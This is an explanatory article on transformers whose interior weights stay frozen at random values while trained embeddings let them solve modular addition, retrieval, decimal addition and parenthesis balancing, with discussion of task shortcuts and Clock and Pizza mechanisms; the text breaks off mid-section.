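# Transformers with frozen random internals that still solve algorithmic tasks

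## What is a transformer with a frozen random interior?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It can learn to add ten-digit numbers or check whether parentheses balance even when nearly all of its weights keep their random initial values. Training then changes only the tables that turn input symbols into vectors and the matrix that turns the final vector into a prediction.

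Zhong and Andreas (2024) reported this result in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* and named such a model a random transformer. Despite the name, only the interior of the finished model, which consists of the attention, MLP and normalisation layers, is random. The embedding and unembedding are trained.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model reads a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, such as word fragments in ordinary text or single symbols in toy tasks. In Zhong and Andreas's parenthesis task, the string (())()? becomes the token numbers 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 3. The correct next token is 2, which means "balanced" in the answer position. Their models are based on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives GPT-2's full computation, and the formulas below follow that paper but omit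 most of the constant "bias" terms.

**Embedding.** The model holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary and one for every position in the sequence. It looks up both and adds them:

$$h_t = E_{\text{token}}[x_t] + E_{\text{pos}}[t]$$

The position vectors are there because attention weighs a set of vectors without regard to where they stand.

**Layer normalisation.** Before each of the two operations that follow, the model rescales the vector at each position:

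$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $h$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ are parameters that ordinary training adjusts.

**Attention.** This is the only step in which positions exchange information. From each normalised vector $\tilde h_t$ the model computes a query, a key and a value:

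$$q_t = W_q\tilde h_t,\qquad k_t = W_k\tilde h_t,\qquad v_t = W_v\tilde h_t$$

It compares the query at position $t$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The softmax function then turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_s/\sqrt{d_a})}{\sum_{u\le t}\exp(q_t^\top k_u/\sqrt{d_a})},\qquad a_t = \sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{ts}\,v_s$$

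Here $d_a$ is the dimension of a query vector, and the weights $\alpha_{ts}$ form the attention pattern. A layer runs several such heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and another matrix combines their outputs.

**MLP.** A multilayer perceptron then processes each position separately, with two matrices and a nonlinear function between them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h) = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1\tilde h)$$

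GELU multiplies a number $z$ by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$, so it leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values close to zero.

**Residual connections.** The model adds the output of each operation to the vector that was already there:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(h))_t,\qquad h_t \leftarrow h_t + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h_t))$$

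Residual connections carry the original embedding up through the network, so a random layer that does nothing useful adds noise to it but doesn't replace it.

**Unembedding.** After the last layer and one final normalisation, a matrix $U$ with one row per token produces a score for each possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \mathrm{softmax}(U h_n)$$

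### Random weights, and what freezing does

All training starts from random weights. Following GPT-2, Zhong and Andreas draw the entries of most matrices from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. For the MLP weights they divide 0.02 by $\sqrt{2m}$, where $m$ is the number of layers, which gives 0.01 in a two-layer model. Biases start at zero, and each normalisation layer starts with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports that 0.02 is still the default in Hugging Face's library for the much newer architectures the paper covers, and uses that value in runs that keep a model's trained input embedding and redraw everything inside the layers.

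An untrained attention head spreads its attention fairly evenly over vectors chosen without regard to its weights, as a rough calculation shows. At width 1,024 a normalised vector has length 32, so each entry of a query or key has a standard deviation of 0.02 × 32 = 0.64. The score entering the softmax then has a standard deviation of 0.64², or about 0.41, however many entries the query has. A difference of 0.41 between two scores makes one attention weight only about 1.5 times the other. Larger embeddings would not sharpen the first layer's pattern, because normalisation divides out their length and its scale stays at 1. To sharpen it, training has to find directions that the random matrices stretch more than usual.

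Gradient descent finds them by the ordinary route. It computes how the loss $\ell$, the penalty for wrong predictions, would respond to a small change in each parameter, and moves the parameter the other way. To freeze a weight is to skip its update. If $h^{(0)}$ stands for the embedded sequence and $h^{(i)}$ for the output of layer $i$, the gradient for the embedding is a product of factors:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial E} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h^{(m)}}\;\frac{\partial h^{(m)}}{\partial h^{(m-1)}}\cdots\frac{\partial h^{(1)}}{\partial h^{(0)}}\;\frac{\partial h^{(0)}}{\partial E}$$

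The middle factors contain the random weights, so the error at the output passes back through the frozen layers to reach the embedding tables. The update $E \leftarrow E - \eta\,\partial\ell/\partial E$, with step size $\eta$, does not change those layers. The trained tables fit one particular draw of the random weights.

Let $F$ stand for the interior, $F_0$ for its random starting values, and $\mathcal{L}(E,F,U)$ for the sum of $-\log p(x_{n+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$ over the training data. Full training, on the left, and embedding-only training, on the right, then look for

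$$\underset{E,\,F,\,U}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(E,F,U)\qquad\qquad\underset{E,\,U}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(E,F_0,U)$$

Zhong and Andreas take success at the right-hand problem to mean that the random interior can already perform the task, given a suitable encoding of inputs and outputs. Lookup tables with many entries can store a lot of information, but these tables treat each token and each position in isolation. Every opening parenthesis gets the same token vector, whatever surrounds it. The frozen layers therefore have to compute anything that depends on two tokens jointly, such as whether the parentheses balance.

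The parenthesis model is also the one with the least room for storage. It has two layers, a width of 1,024, a vocabulary of four tokens and space for 80 positions:

| Part | Parameters | Status |
|---|---:|---|
| Token embedding | 4,096 | trained |
| Positional embedding | 81,920 | trained |
| Unembedding | 4,096 | trained |
| **Total trained** | **90,112** | |
| Interior | **25,194,496** | frozen |

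Training adjusts 0.36% of the model's parameters, and nine tenths of those are in position vectors. The frozen weights include about 8.4 million in attention and 16.8 million in the MLPs. Other tasks need larger vocabularies, which add trained parameters. The retrieval model, for example, trains 626,688 parameters around an interior of the same size. Widening a model reduces the fraction that is trained, because the trained tables grow in proportion to the width while the interior grows with the square of the width.

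### Reservoirs and reprogrammed networks

Leaving part of a network random is an old idea. Shen, Baevski and colleagues (2020), in *Reservoir Transformers*, trace it back to perceptrons of the early 1960s. Its best-known form is reservoir computing, which grew out of two designs of the early 2000s: the echo state network, and the liquid state machine, which uses spiking neurons. An echo state network keeps an internal state $s_t$ and updates it with every input $x_t$:

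$$s_{t+1} = \phi(W_R\,s_t + W_{\text{in}}\,x_t),\qquad y_t = C\,s_t$$

The function $\phi$ is nonlinear, the matrices $W_R$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ are random and fixed, and training sets only the readout $C$. Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way* that the influence of the starting state has to fade over time, which designers usually ensure by keeping the largest eigenvalue of $W_R$ below one in absolute value. The reservoir spreads the input over many nonlinear dimensions. By a 1965 theorem of Thomas Cover, this makes it more likely that a linear readout can separate the cases of interest. Fitting the readout takes little compute because with squared error it is linear regression, and no gradient has to pass through the reservoir.

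The same recipe in a transformer would be to train $U$ and leave $E$ random. Zhong and Andreas tried this, and it did not come close to perfect accuracy on any of their four algorithmic tasks. A trained readout can only combine the states that the random network produces. Training the embedding as well changes those states, but it makes optimisation harder because gradients must run through every layer and the loss is no longer convex.

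The idea of training the input comes from a different source, *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018). The paper describes how six image classifiers were made to do other jobs without changing their weights. For one job, recognising handwritten digits, the researchers placed a small picture of a digit in the middle of a large frame of trainable pixels, and assigned the classifier's first ten labels to the ten digits in advance. With a trained frame, the classifiers recognised 95 to 98% of new digits. The method depends on nonlinearity, because in a linear model the frame could only push all answers towards one class, without changing how the model processes the picture.

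They also tried it on the same six architectures with random weights. One reached 93%, while the other five stayed below 46%, some no better than guessing. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the original training matters, but they allowed that the random weights might have been badly scaled. Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, give good reason to prefer the scaling explanation. They proved that random two-layer networks no wider than their input can be reprogrammed to arbitrarily high accuracy on a family of simple two-class problems. In their experiments, random versions of six realistic architectures came close to the trained classifiers on handwritten digits, provided that the normalisation layers had suitable starting values. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) extends the theory to a one-layer transformer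 whose weights are all random, including the embedding. The transformer is steered with a soft prompt, which is a sequence of freely chosen vectors in the input.

Two transformer experiments preceded Zhong and Andreas's, with mixed results. In *Not all parameters are born equal*, Bogoychev (2020) trained only the embeddings of a Turkish–English translation model. It scored 4.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 24.3 for the fully trained model. Translation is far harder than balancing parentheses, and Bogoychev's model used the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, whereas Zhong and Andreas kept the two separate.

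Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, took a GPT-2 pretrained on text, froze its attention and MLP layers, and trained its input layer, output layer, position vectors and normalisation parameters on unrelated tasks. For comparison, they did the same with random layers. The random version compared two five-bit strings bit by bit without error, but it scored 75.8% on recalling longer strings, where the pretrained version scored 100%. The random version is nearly a random transformer in Zhong and Andreas's sense, but Lu and colleagues also trained its internal normalisation parameters.

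Several later models freeze less of the interior or add trained parts to it. Shen and colleagues' reservoir transformers place frozen random layers among trained ones. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) introduces Frozen-QK, which freezes only the query and key weights. Hazan and colleagues freeze the whole random backbone and give each of its matrices an adapter, a trained correction made from two thin matrices.

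| Model | Input side | Interior | Output side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical reservoir | random | random | trained |
| Random transformer | trained | random | trained |
| Reservoir transformer | trained | some layers random, the others trained | trained |
| Frozen-QK | trained | queries and keys random, the rest trained | trained |
| Random backbone with adapters | trained | weight matrices random; adapters, a scaling factor per matrix and normalisation trained | trained |

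The random transformer is the cleanest of these cases for anyone who wants to know where a mechanism comes from. When researchers find a head in a fully trained model that looks up a matching symbol, they normally credit training with having built it. In a random transformer training never touched the head. Yet the lookup was not simply sitting in the weights either. In the first layer, the score between positions $t$ and $s$ is

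$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_a}}\;\tilde h_t^{\top}\,\big(W_q^{\top}W_k\big)\,\tilde h_s$$

The matrix in the middle is random and fixed, and training sets the vectors on either side of it. According to Zhong and Andreas, the middle contains the circuits from the start, and suitable embeddings give access to them. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) compares the embedding to a program running on a fixed machine, which would place the algorithm in the trained part. Did training produce the mechanisms that researchers find in such a model, or do the embeddings exploit random computation that was already there?

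## Which algorithmic tasks can a random transformer solve?

The main evidence that embedding-only training works comes from four small tasks on which Zhong and Andreas compared random transformers with fully trained ones. At a width of 1,024, the random transformers scored 100% on all four. Some of the tasks have shortcuts, so the scores are much stronger evidence for some tasks than for others.

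### The four tasks

**Modular addition.** The model receives two numbers from 0 to 198 and has to return the remainder of their sum after division by 199. For 150 and 100, the answer is 51. Each number is a single token with its own vector, so before training the model has no information that 150 follows 149. Zhong and Andreas shuffled the 39,601 possible inputs, trained on 95% and tested on the remaining 5%, about 1,980 pairs. They used the same split for every run.

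In **needle-in-a-haystack retrieval**, the model reads a list of markers, each followed by a value, and then one of the markers again. It has to return that marker's value. For the input a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b, the answer is 2. Each list has 1 to 30 pairs, with every length equally likely, and the values are integers from 1 to 127. The final b has a different token number from the b in the list, so the model can't just look for two identical vectors, and training has to make the two tokens correspond.

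**Decimal addition.** The model adds two ten-digit numbers, reading them and writing the answer one digit at a time, lowest digit first. With two-digit numbers, for example, 39 + 71 = 110 becomes the input 9 3 + 1 7 = and the output 0 1 1. This order makes the task easier because carries move from the lowest digit upwards. When the model writes a digit, it has already written the lower digits that determine the carry.

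**Parenthesis balancing.** The model reads up to 60 parentheses and a question mark, and answers whether the string is balanced. A string is balanced if it has as many closing as opening parentheses and no prefix has more closing than opening ones. The string `)(` is therefore unbalanced, although the totals match. Uniformly random strings are almost never balanced and are usually easy to reject, so Zhong and Andreas built harder ones. Two thirds of the time they started from a balanced string. They then swapped some randomly chosen pairs of positions with probability one half and, independently, flipped some parentheses with probability one half. By a rough estimate, most of the resulting strings are unbalanced, so a model that always answered "unbalanced" would be right more than half the time.

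### Training and accuracy

All the models have two layers. Zhong and Andreas trained the transformers with AdamW, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size to each parameter, at a learning rate of 0.001. For modular addition they made 5,000 passes through the training pairs. For the other tasks they took 10,000 steps, each on 1,000 new examples (ten million in total), and tested on a fixed set. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a test sum will almost never have appeared in training. Zhong and Andreas ran every experiment from ten random initialisations, without early stopping, and reported the median test accuracy.

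For comparison they also trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward.

| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | LSTM, fully trained, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
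| Decimal addition | 100% | 100% | 53.0% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 92.3% | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

Zhong and Andreas report perfect accuracy consistently across restarts, which is stronger evidence than a median of 100%, since that requires only about half of the ten runs to be perfect. Each restart draws new random internal weights, so success doesn't depend on a lucky draw.

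Which tasks a random transformer can solve depends on its width. At width 16, it learned almost nothing except a partial test for balanced parentheses. It scored 1.3% on modular addition, where guessing would score 0.5%. On retrieval it scored 7.5%, while naming a random value from the list would score about 13%, averaged over the list lengths. Its 26.6% on decimal addition overstates its ability. A model that can't add would almost never get every digit of a sum right, so the score probably counts output tokens individually, and a few of those are easy, such as the marker that ends the answer. The fully trained model also failed at retrieval at this width, but it reached 97.2% on modular addition and 100% on parentheses. Full training can shape the interior to make good use of 16 dimensions, whereas a model with a frozen interior needs many more dimensions before training can find a few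 usable ones.

In the parenthesis row, the random transformer of width 1,024 beat the fully trained one, which scored 92.3%, but this should not be credited to freezing the interior. Zhong and Andreas attribute the lower score to imperfect hyperparameters, and their much smaller fully trained model solved the task easily. Liu and colleagues later had the same problem using the same data generator, learning rate and number of steps. Their fully trained transformer reached 93.0% with attention, residual connections and layer normalisation, and 100% without the normalisation. The wide network can evidently represent the solution, but gradient descent does not reliably find it under these settings.

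### Training only some of the tables

Zhong and Andreas repeated the experiments at width 1,024, but trained only one or two of the three tables and left the rest at their random values.

| Trained tables | Modular addition, training pairs | Modular addition, test pairs | Retrieval | Decimal addition | Parenthesis balancing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unembedding | 47.9% | 0.4% | 17.7% | 27.3% | 92.3% |
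| Token and positional embeddings | 68.3% | 1.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Token embedding and unembedding | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 48.5% | 100% |

Training only the unembedding is the classical reservoir set-up, and its failure is clearest on modular addition. The readout fitted 47.9% of the training pairs but scored 0.4% on new ones, no better than guessing. The random interior turns each pair of numbers into a pattern distinctive enough for a linear readout to memorise almost half of them. But the patterns do not reflect the arithmetic, so pairs with the same answer, such as 150 + 100 and 149 + 101, need not produce similar patterns. Retrieval accuracy was 17.7%, only slightly better than picking a value from the list at random, and accuracy on decimal addition was about the same as the width-16 model's. Training the input tables as well raised the test score on modular addition to 100%,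 with the same kind of frozen interior.

With both embeddings trained and the unembedding left random, the model still solved three of the four tasks. A random unembedding gives each possible answer a random direction, and on these three tasks training the embeddings was enough to make the final vector point in the correct direction. The model failed on modular addition, with 68.3% accuracy on the training pairs and 1.2% on the test pairs. A likely reason is that modular addition requires the model to compute the answer and then map 199 different results to 199 unrelated directions. In retrieval, the answer already appears in the input, so training can adjust each value's vector until the frozen layers map it to the right output direction.

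Leaving the position vectors random hurt decimal addition most. To add two numbers, the model has to combine digits with the same place value, which are eleven positions apart in the input, and random position vectors contain no such regularity. Modular addition doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. Parenthesis balancing does, but it still worked with random position vectors, presumably because each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so even plain averaging gives a result that depends on order. In that version, only 8,192 parameters are trained, about 0.03% of the model's total, and the accuracy is still 100%.

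Zhong and Andreas conclude that the model can complete all the tasks reliably only if all three tables are trained. This is true for the tasks as a set, but for each individual task, at least one of the tables could stay random without hurting performance.

### Shortcuts in the tasks

The test for modular addition is weak. Swapping the two numbers leaves their sum unchanged, and the training set contains 95% of all pairs, so it nearly always includes the swapped version of a test pair. A model that memorised the training pairs and ignored order would therefore score about 95% on the test without learning any arithmetic. The random transformer's 100% exceeds that by roughly a hundred test pairs, so memorisation and symmetry can't fully explain its score. The trained embeddings also arrange the numbers in circles, which a lookup table would not need. Holding out half of the pairs would have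 made the test far more convincing, because the memorisation strategy would then score only about 50%.

The size of this task is also slightly uncertain. Zhong and Andreas give the modulus as 199 in both the preprint and the published version, but they list 99,328 parameters for the token embedding. At width 1,024, that is only 97 vectors, and a modulus of 199 needs at least 199. Their plot of the trained embeddings colours the tokens on a scale that runs to at least 180, so the stated modulus is probably right, and the parameter count may come from an earlier run with a smaller modulus. None of the accuracy figures depends on the parameter count.

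Parenthesis balancing has a more serious shortcut, which Zhong and Andreas's own baseline exposes. They replaced attention with a plain prefix sum, in which every position adds up the vectors at all positions so far, whatever the tokens are. A two-layer model of this kind with width 512 scored 97.3%. It is easy to see why. Let $c_s$ be +1 for an opening parenthesis and −1 for a closing one. Then

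$$d_t=\sum_{s\le t}c_s,\qquad \text{balanced}\iff d_n=0\ \text{ and }\ \sum_{t\le n}\mathbf 1[d_t<0]=0$$

where $d_t$ is the nesting depth after $t$ symbols and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first layer can compute $d_t$ at every position and its MLP can flag negative depths. The second layer then adds up the flags. No attention head has to select anything.

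An even cruder shortcut is to check only whether $d_n = 0$. This fails only on strings such as `)(`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. The model with a trained unembedding and the wide fully trained model may both have learned something like this, since each scored 92.3%. A random transformer that solves the task perfectly is more accurate than either shortcut, but its success is poor evidence that frozen attention heads carry out anything like a search.

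The prefix-sum model scored only 17.7% on retrieval and 26.4% on decimal addition, the other two tasks Zhong and Andreas gave it. They take these low scores as confirmation that the tasks are hard. That holds up for retrieval but needs qualifying for addition, because Dong and colleagues trained a transformer called MixiT that added ten-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. MixiT's attention patterns are random, fixed and the same for every input, while its other weights are trained. It also reached 100% on addition modulo 599 and 96.2% on parentheses, but only 11.2% on retrieval from lists of up to 30 pairs. So a model can add without adapting its attention to the input, provided that it can mix positions in more varied ways than a single running sum and that training can adjust its MLPs.

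Retrieval is the most informative of the four tasks about attention because the position of the answer changes with every list, so no fixed attention pattern works for all of them. A random transformer that retrieves correctly must therefore have frozen heads whose attention varies usefully with the tokens. Zhong and Andreas found attention patterns in such a model that resemble those of fully trained models.

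They also order three of the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages by the kind of machine needed to recognise them. Retrieval is lowest, parentheses in the middle and decimal addition highest. This order doesn't predict which tasks need input-dependent attention, since fixed mixing fails on retrieval.

### Is the effect specific to transformers?

Zhong and Andreas attribute the success of embedding-only training to an inductive bias of the transformer, meaning a built-in tendency towards certain solutions. They write in their discussion that suitable embeddings give access to such circuits in random transformers but not in LSTMs. In the introduction, they also compare random transformers with "similarly trained" recurrent models.

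The experiments don't support this. The LSTM in the accuracy table is fully trained, and neither version of the paper reports one with frozen recurrent weights. The table does show that a random transformer can beat a fully trained LSTM on decimal addition. The two differ by half a percentage point on retrieval and not at all on the remaining two tasks. The addition result comes from one learning rate, 0.005, and 10,000 steps, so the LSTM might have done better with other settings or longer training.

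The missing control is an LSTM with trained embeddings and readout but recurrent weights frozen at their random values. If it failed on retrieval and addition at comparable widths, the claim about transformers would have some basis. There is already reason to doubt a strong version of that claim, because Englert and Lazić's random image classifiers, which are not transformers, could also perform a new task once the input was given a trained frame. Attention may well make retrieval easier for a random network, since it compares positions directly while an LSTM has to compress the whole list into its memory, but this conjecture is untested and concerns only one task.

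### Later experiments on the same tasks

Two later groups repeated parts of the work. Liu and colleagues balanced parentheses with a random two-layer transformer of width 1,024, averaged over five seeds. They drew its weights from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian one, and they added components one at a time:

| Random interior | Accuracy on parentheses |
|---|---:|
| Attention only | 94.4% |
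| Attention and residual connections | 95.4% |
| Attention, residual connections and normalisation | 100% |
| With frozen random MLPs, no normalisation | 100% |
| With frozen random MLPs and normalisation | 100% |

The result therefore holds with a different distribution of random weights, and it doesn't require MLPs. Given the prefix-sum baseline, the 94.4% for attention alone is less impressive than it looks. Liu and colleagues also tested a task related to the retrieval task, in which the model finds the last earlier occurrence of a token and returns what came after it. On this task, the random transformer with residual connections and normalisation reached 96.1% at a width of only 456.

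Dong and colleagues repeated the ten-digit addition experiment with a fixed training sample of 50,000 pairs instead of a stream of new ones, and a two-layer random transformer still reached 100% accuracy on sums it had not seen. This shows that embedding-only training can learn the procedure from far fewer than ten million examples. With eight layers, however, accuracy fell to 23.5%, so two layers was a favourable choice in the original experiments.

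*Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) used a frozen random transformer with six layers and a width of 5,376 as a control for a pretrained model, training only a thin linear interface around it. On sequences of length 30, the random transformer got about 30% of the bits wrong when copying and 38% when adding binary numbers, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't contradict Zhong and Andreas's result, because the interface, depth and training schedule all differ, but it shows that a very wide random interior doesn't guarantee success, even on copying.

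Neither Liu and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues repeated modular addition or the original retrieval task with embedding-only training. For retrieval, where the evidence about attention is strongest, the 100% accuracy comes only from Zhong and Andreas's own ten runs. They have published their code, and rerunning the task with a frozen LSTM for comparison would need little more than two-layer models and 10,000 training steps.

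## How do trained embeddings get a random network to retrieve and to add?

Retrieval requires attention that changes with the list, but a random head initially spreads its attention almost evenly. Training can change only the vectors that enter the frozen head, and that is enough to make the head attend sharply to one token.

### Choosing the scores of a frozen head

The first-layer score $\tilde h_t^{\top}M\,\tilde h_s$, with $M=W_q^{\top}W_k/\sqrt{d_a}$, is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed. The random draw fixes $M$, so training sets the scores by choosing the embeddings.

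The numbers in this example are calculated, not taken from a trained model. The width is 1,024, the head has 64 dimensions, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, and normalisation gives every vector a length of 32. A vector unrelated to the head produces a query of length about 5.1, because $W_q$ responds to only 64 of the 1,024 dimensions. A vector that lies entirely within those 64 dimensions produces a query four times as long, about 20.5. The same holds for keys.

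| Vector on the query side | Vector on the key side | Query length | Key length | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| unrelated to the head | unrelated to the head | 5.1 | 5.1 | near 0, s.d. 0.4 |
| aligned with the key | unrelated to the head | 20.5 | 5.1 | 13 |
| aligned | aligned | 20.5 | 20.5 | 52 |

In the middle row, the random matrix determines the key, and training has only aligned the query with it. The score is 20.5 × 5.1 / 8, or about 13. Scores for unrelated keys at other positions are spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.6. Even on the longest retrieval inputs, which have 61 tokens, softmax would put more than 99.9% of the attention on the chosen position.

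Token vectors usually encode other information too. If the aligned part makes up only half of each vector's length, the score in the last row falls from 52 to 13, which is still more than enough. Such alignment would not arise by chance, since the cosine between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/32.

Gradient descent finds the alignment easily. The gradient of the score is $M^{\top}\tilde h_t$ with respect to $\tilde h_s$ and $M\tilde h_s$ with respect to $\tilde h_t$. If more attention to position $s$ would lower the loss, each update turns the two vectors so that $M\tilde h_s$ aligns more closely with $\tilde h_t$, and the gradients grow as the vectors turn.

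The middle row works for almost any key, so the random head has no built-in tendency to match one particular token with another. It provides a general way to compare vectors, and training determines which tokens match.

### Retrieval in two layers

Zhong and Andreas plot the attention of one head in each layer of a random transformer for the input a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b. In the first layer, each value attends to the marker just before it, so the 2 at position 4 attends to the b at position 3. In the second layer, the final b at position 9 attends to the 2 at position 4.

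The architecture shows how these two patterns can produce the answer. After the first layer's attention, the vector at position 4 is roughly

$$h_4 \approx E_{\text{token}}[2]+E_{\text{pos}}[4]+W_oW_v\,\mathrm{LN}\big(E_{\text{token}}[b]+E_{\text{pos}}[3]\big)$$

where $W_o$ is the head's share of the output matrix. The last term is a scrambled copy of b's vector. In the illustrative case it has a length of about 3.3, while the token and position vectors together start with a length of about 0.9, so the original content of position 4 does not drown out the copy, at least early in training.

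The second layer has to recognise the scrambled copy. If $M_2$ is the second head's matrix and $b'$ is the separate token for the final b, the part of the score that matters is

$$E_{\text{token}}[b']^{\top}\,M_2W_oW_v\,E_{\text{token}}[b]$$

up to rescaling by the normalisation layers and leaving out the MLP. This is again a fixed random matrix between two trained vectors. The scrambling does no harm, because training can turn the vector of $b'$ towards whatever direction the copy of b ends up in. The second head then carries the vector of the value 2 through its own random matrices to the last position, and training can fit the unembedding to the result.

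Zhong and Andreas observed only the attention patterns, and their published plot covers a single nine-token input. They do not report switching off either head to see whether accuracy drops.

The first layer's pattern also needs a rule for finding the previous position, which a random matrix does not contain. Trained position vectors can supply it if the query from position 4 matches the key from position 3, the query from position 6 matches the key from position 5, and so on. But the model still retrieved 98.5% of the values with frozen random position vectors. Such vectors cannot systematically direct each value to its neighbour, so that version must find the right marker some other way. Because attention runs only backwards, each value can attend to exactly one marker that the previous value could not. The model could use this difference without position vectors, but whether it does is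 unknown.

The two patterns closely resemble a pair of attention heads that *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes in fully trained models. A head in an earlier layer copies information about the previous token into each position, and the induction head uses this information to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The paper defines an induction head as one that, on repeated sequences of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's score.

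The plot of the random transformer shows something like the first property but does not test the second. The matching also differs, because an induction head finds the same token again, whereas here the embeddings have to contain a separate learned pairing for every marker.

The causal evidence is much better for fully trained models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, ablated single heads more than 50,000 times, and found that removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced the models' use of earlier context. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) switched off the heads that copy single tokens in trained language models, and the models then paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. A similar ablation in the random transformer would show whether it depends on the two heads in the plot.

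### Adding numbers on a circle

Retrieval copies an answer that is already in the input, but modular addition has to produce a new one. A clock face shows how geometry can help. Put the numbers 0 to $p-1$ at equal intervals around a circle, so that the number $a$ has the coordinates

$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The whole number $k$ is the number of steps around the circle between consecutive numbers. Adding two numbers modulo $p$ then corresponds to adding their angles, because a full turn returns to the same point.

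Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a fully trained one-layer transformer that added modulo 113. It is now known as the Clock. The network computes the coordinates of the summed angle with the identities

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb$$

and gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

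For 9 + 5 modulo 12 with $k=1$, the angles are 270° and 150°, so the coordinates are (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5). The identities give (0.5, 0.87), which is the point at 60°, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles with different values of $k$. The five cosine waves all peak at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. When the researchers removed those five frequencies, accuracy dropped to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved the model.

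The Clock has to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a method that avoids this in transformers with constant attention. The Pizza, as they call it, starts from the same circle but averages the two points:

$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

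For 9 and 5 the average is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies halfway between the centre and the edge at an angle of 210°. The average for 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, lies on the edge at 30°. Both points are on the same line through the centre. Every possible answer has its own line, and the network only needs to find the nearest one. Doubling the angle does this, since 2 × 210° and 2 × 30° both come to 60° after removing full turns. An MLP can double an angle approximately with absolute values, because

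$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$$

with an error of at most 0.17. In the example, this approximation gives the answer 2 a score of 0.40, compared with 0.35 for 3 and 0.34 for 1. The answer is right, but the margin is much narrower than the Clock's.

The Pizza fails when two numbers lie opposite each other on the circle. Modulo 12, the average of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the average of 11 and 5, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 4. The two sums therefore can't be distinguished from the averages on this circle. An odd modulus such as 199 has no exact opposites, but the averages of the worst pairs still lie within 1% of the radius from the centre. Using several circles solves the problem, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept just one circle of a trained Pizza model, its accuracy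 was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

Zhong and Andreas found a circle in the random transformer too. It appears when they plot the trained token vectors along their first and third principal components, the directions of greatest and third-greatest variation. The token vectors started out random, so training must have produced the circle.

Such circles are not universal, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes them as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Zhong and colleagues, whose work that paper cites as part of its evidence, found circular embeddings in only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers and 10% of their two-layer ones, using a strict criterion. The arrangement also depends on the task. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), transformers trained on modular multiplication order the numbers by their discrete logarithms,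 which turns multiplication into addition. In a random transformer, only the trained tables can hold a task-specific arrangement.

### Clock or Pizza?

The Clock and the Pizza both start from embeddings arranged in a circle, so finding a circle is not enough to tell which method the frozen layers use. Zhong and Andreas call the random transformer's solution Clock-like based on two measurements that Zhong and colleagues had introduced. Let $Q_{abc}$ be the score that the model gives answer $c$ for the inputs $a$ and $b$.

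**Gradient symmetricity** compares how the score responds to small changes in the two input vectors:

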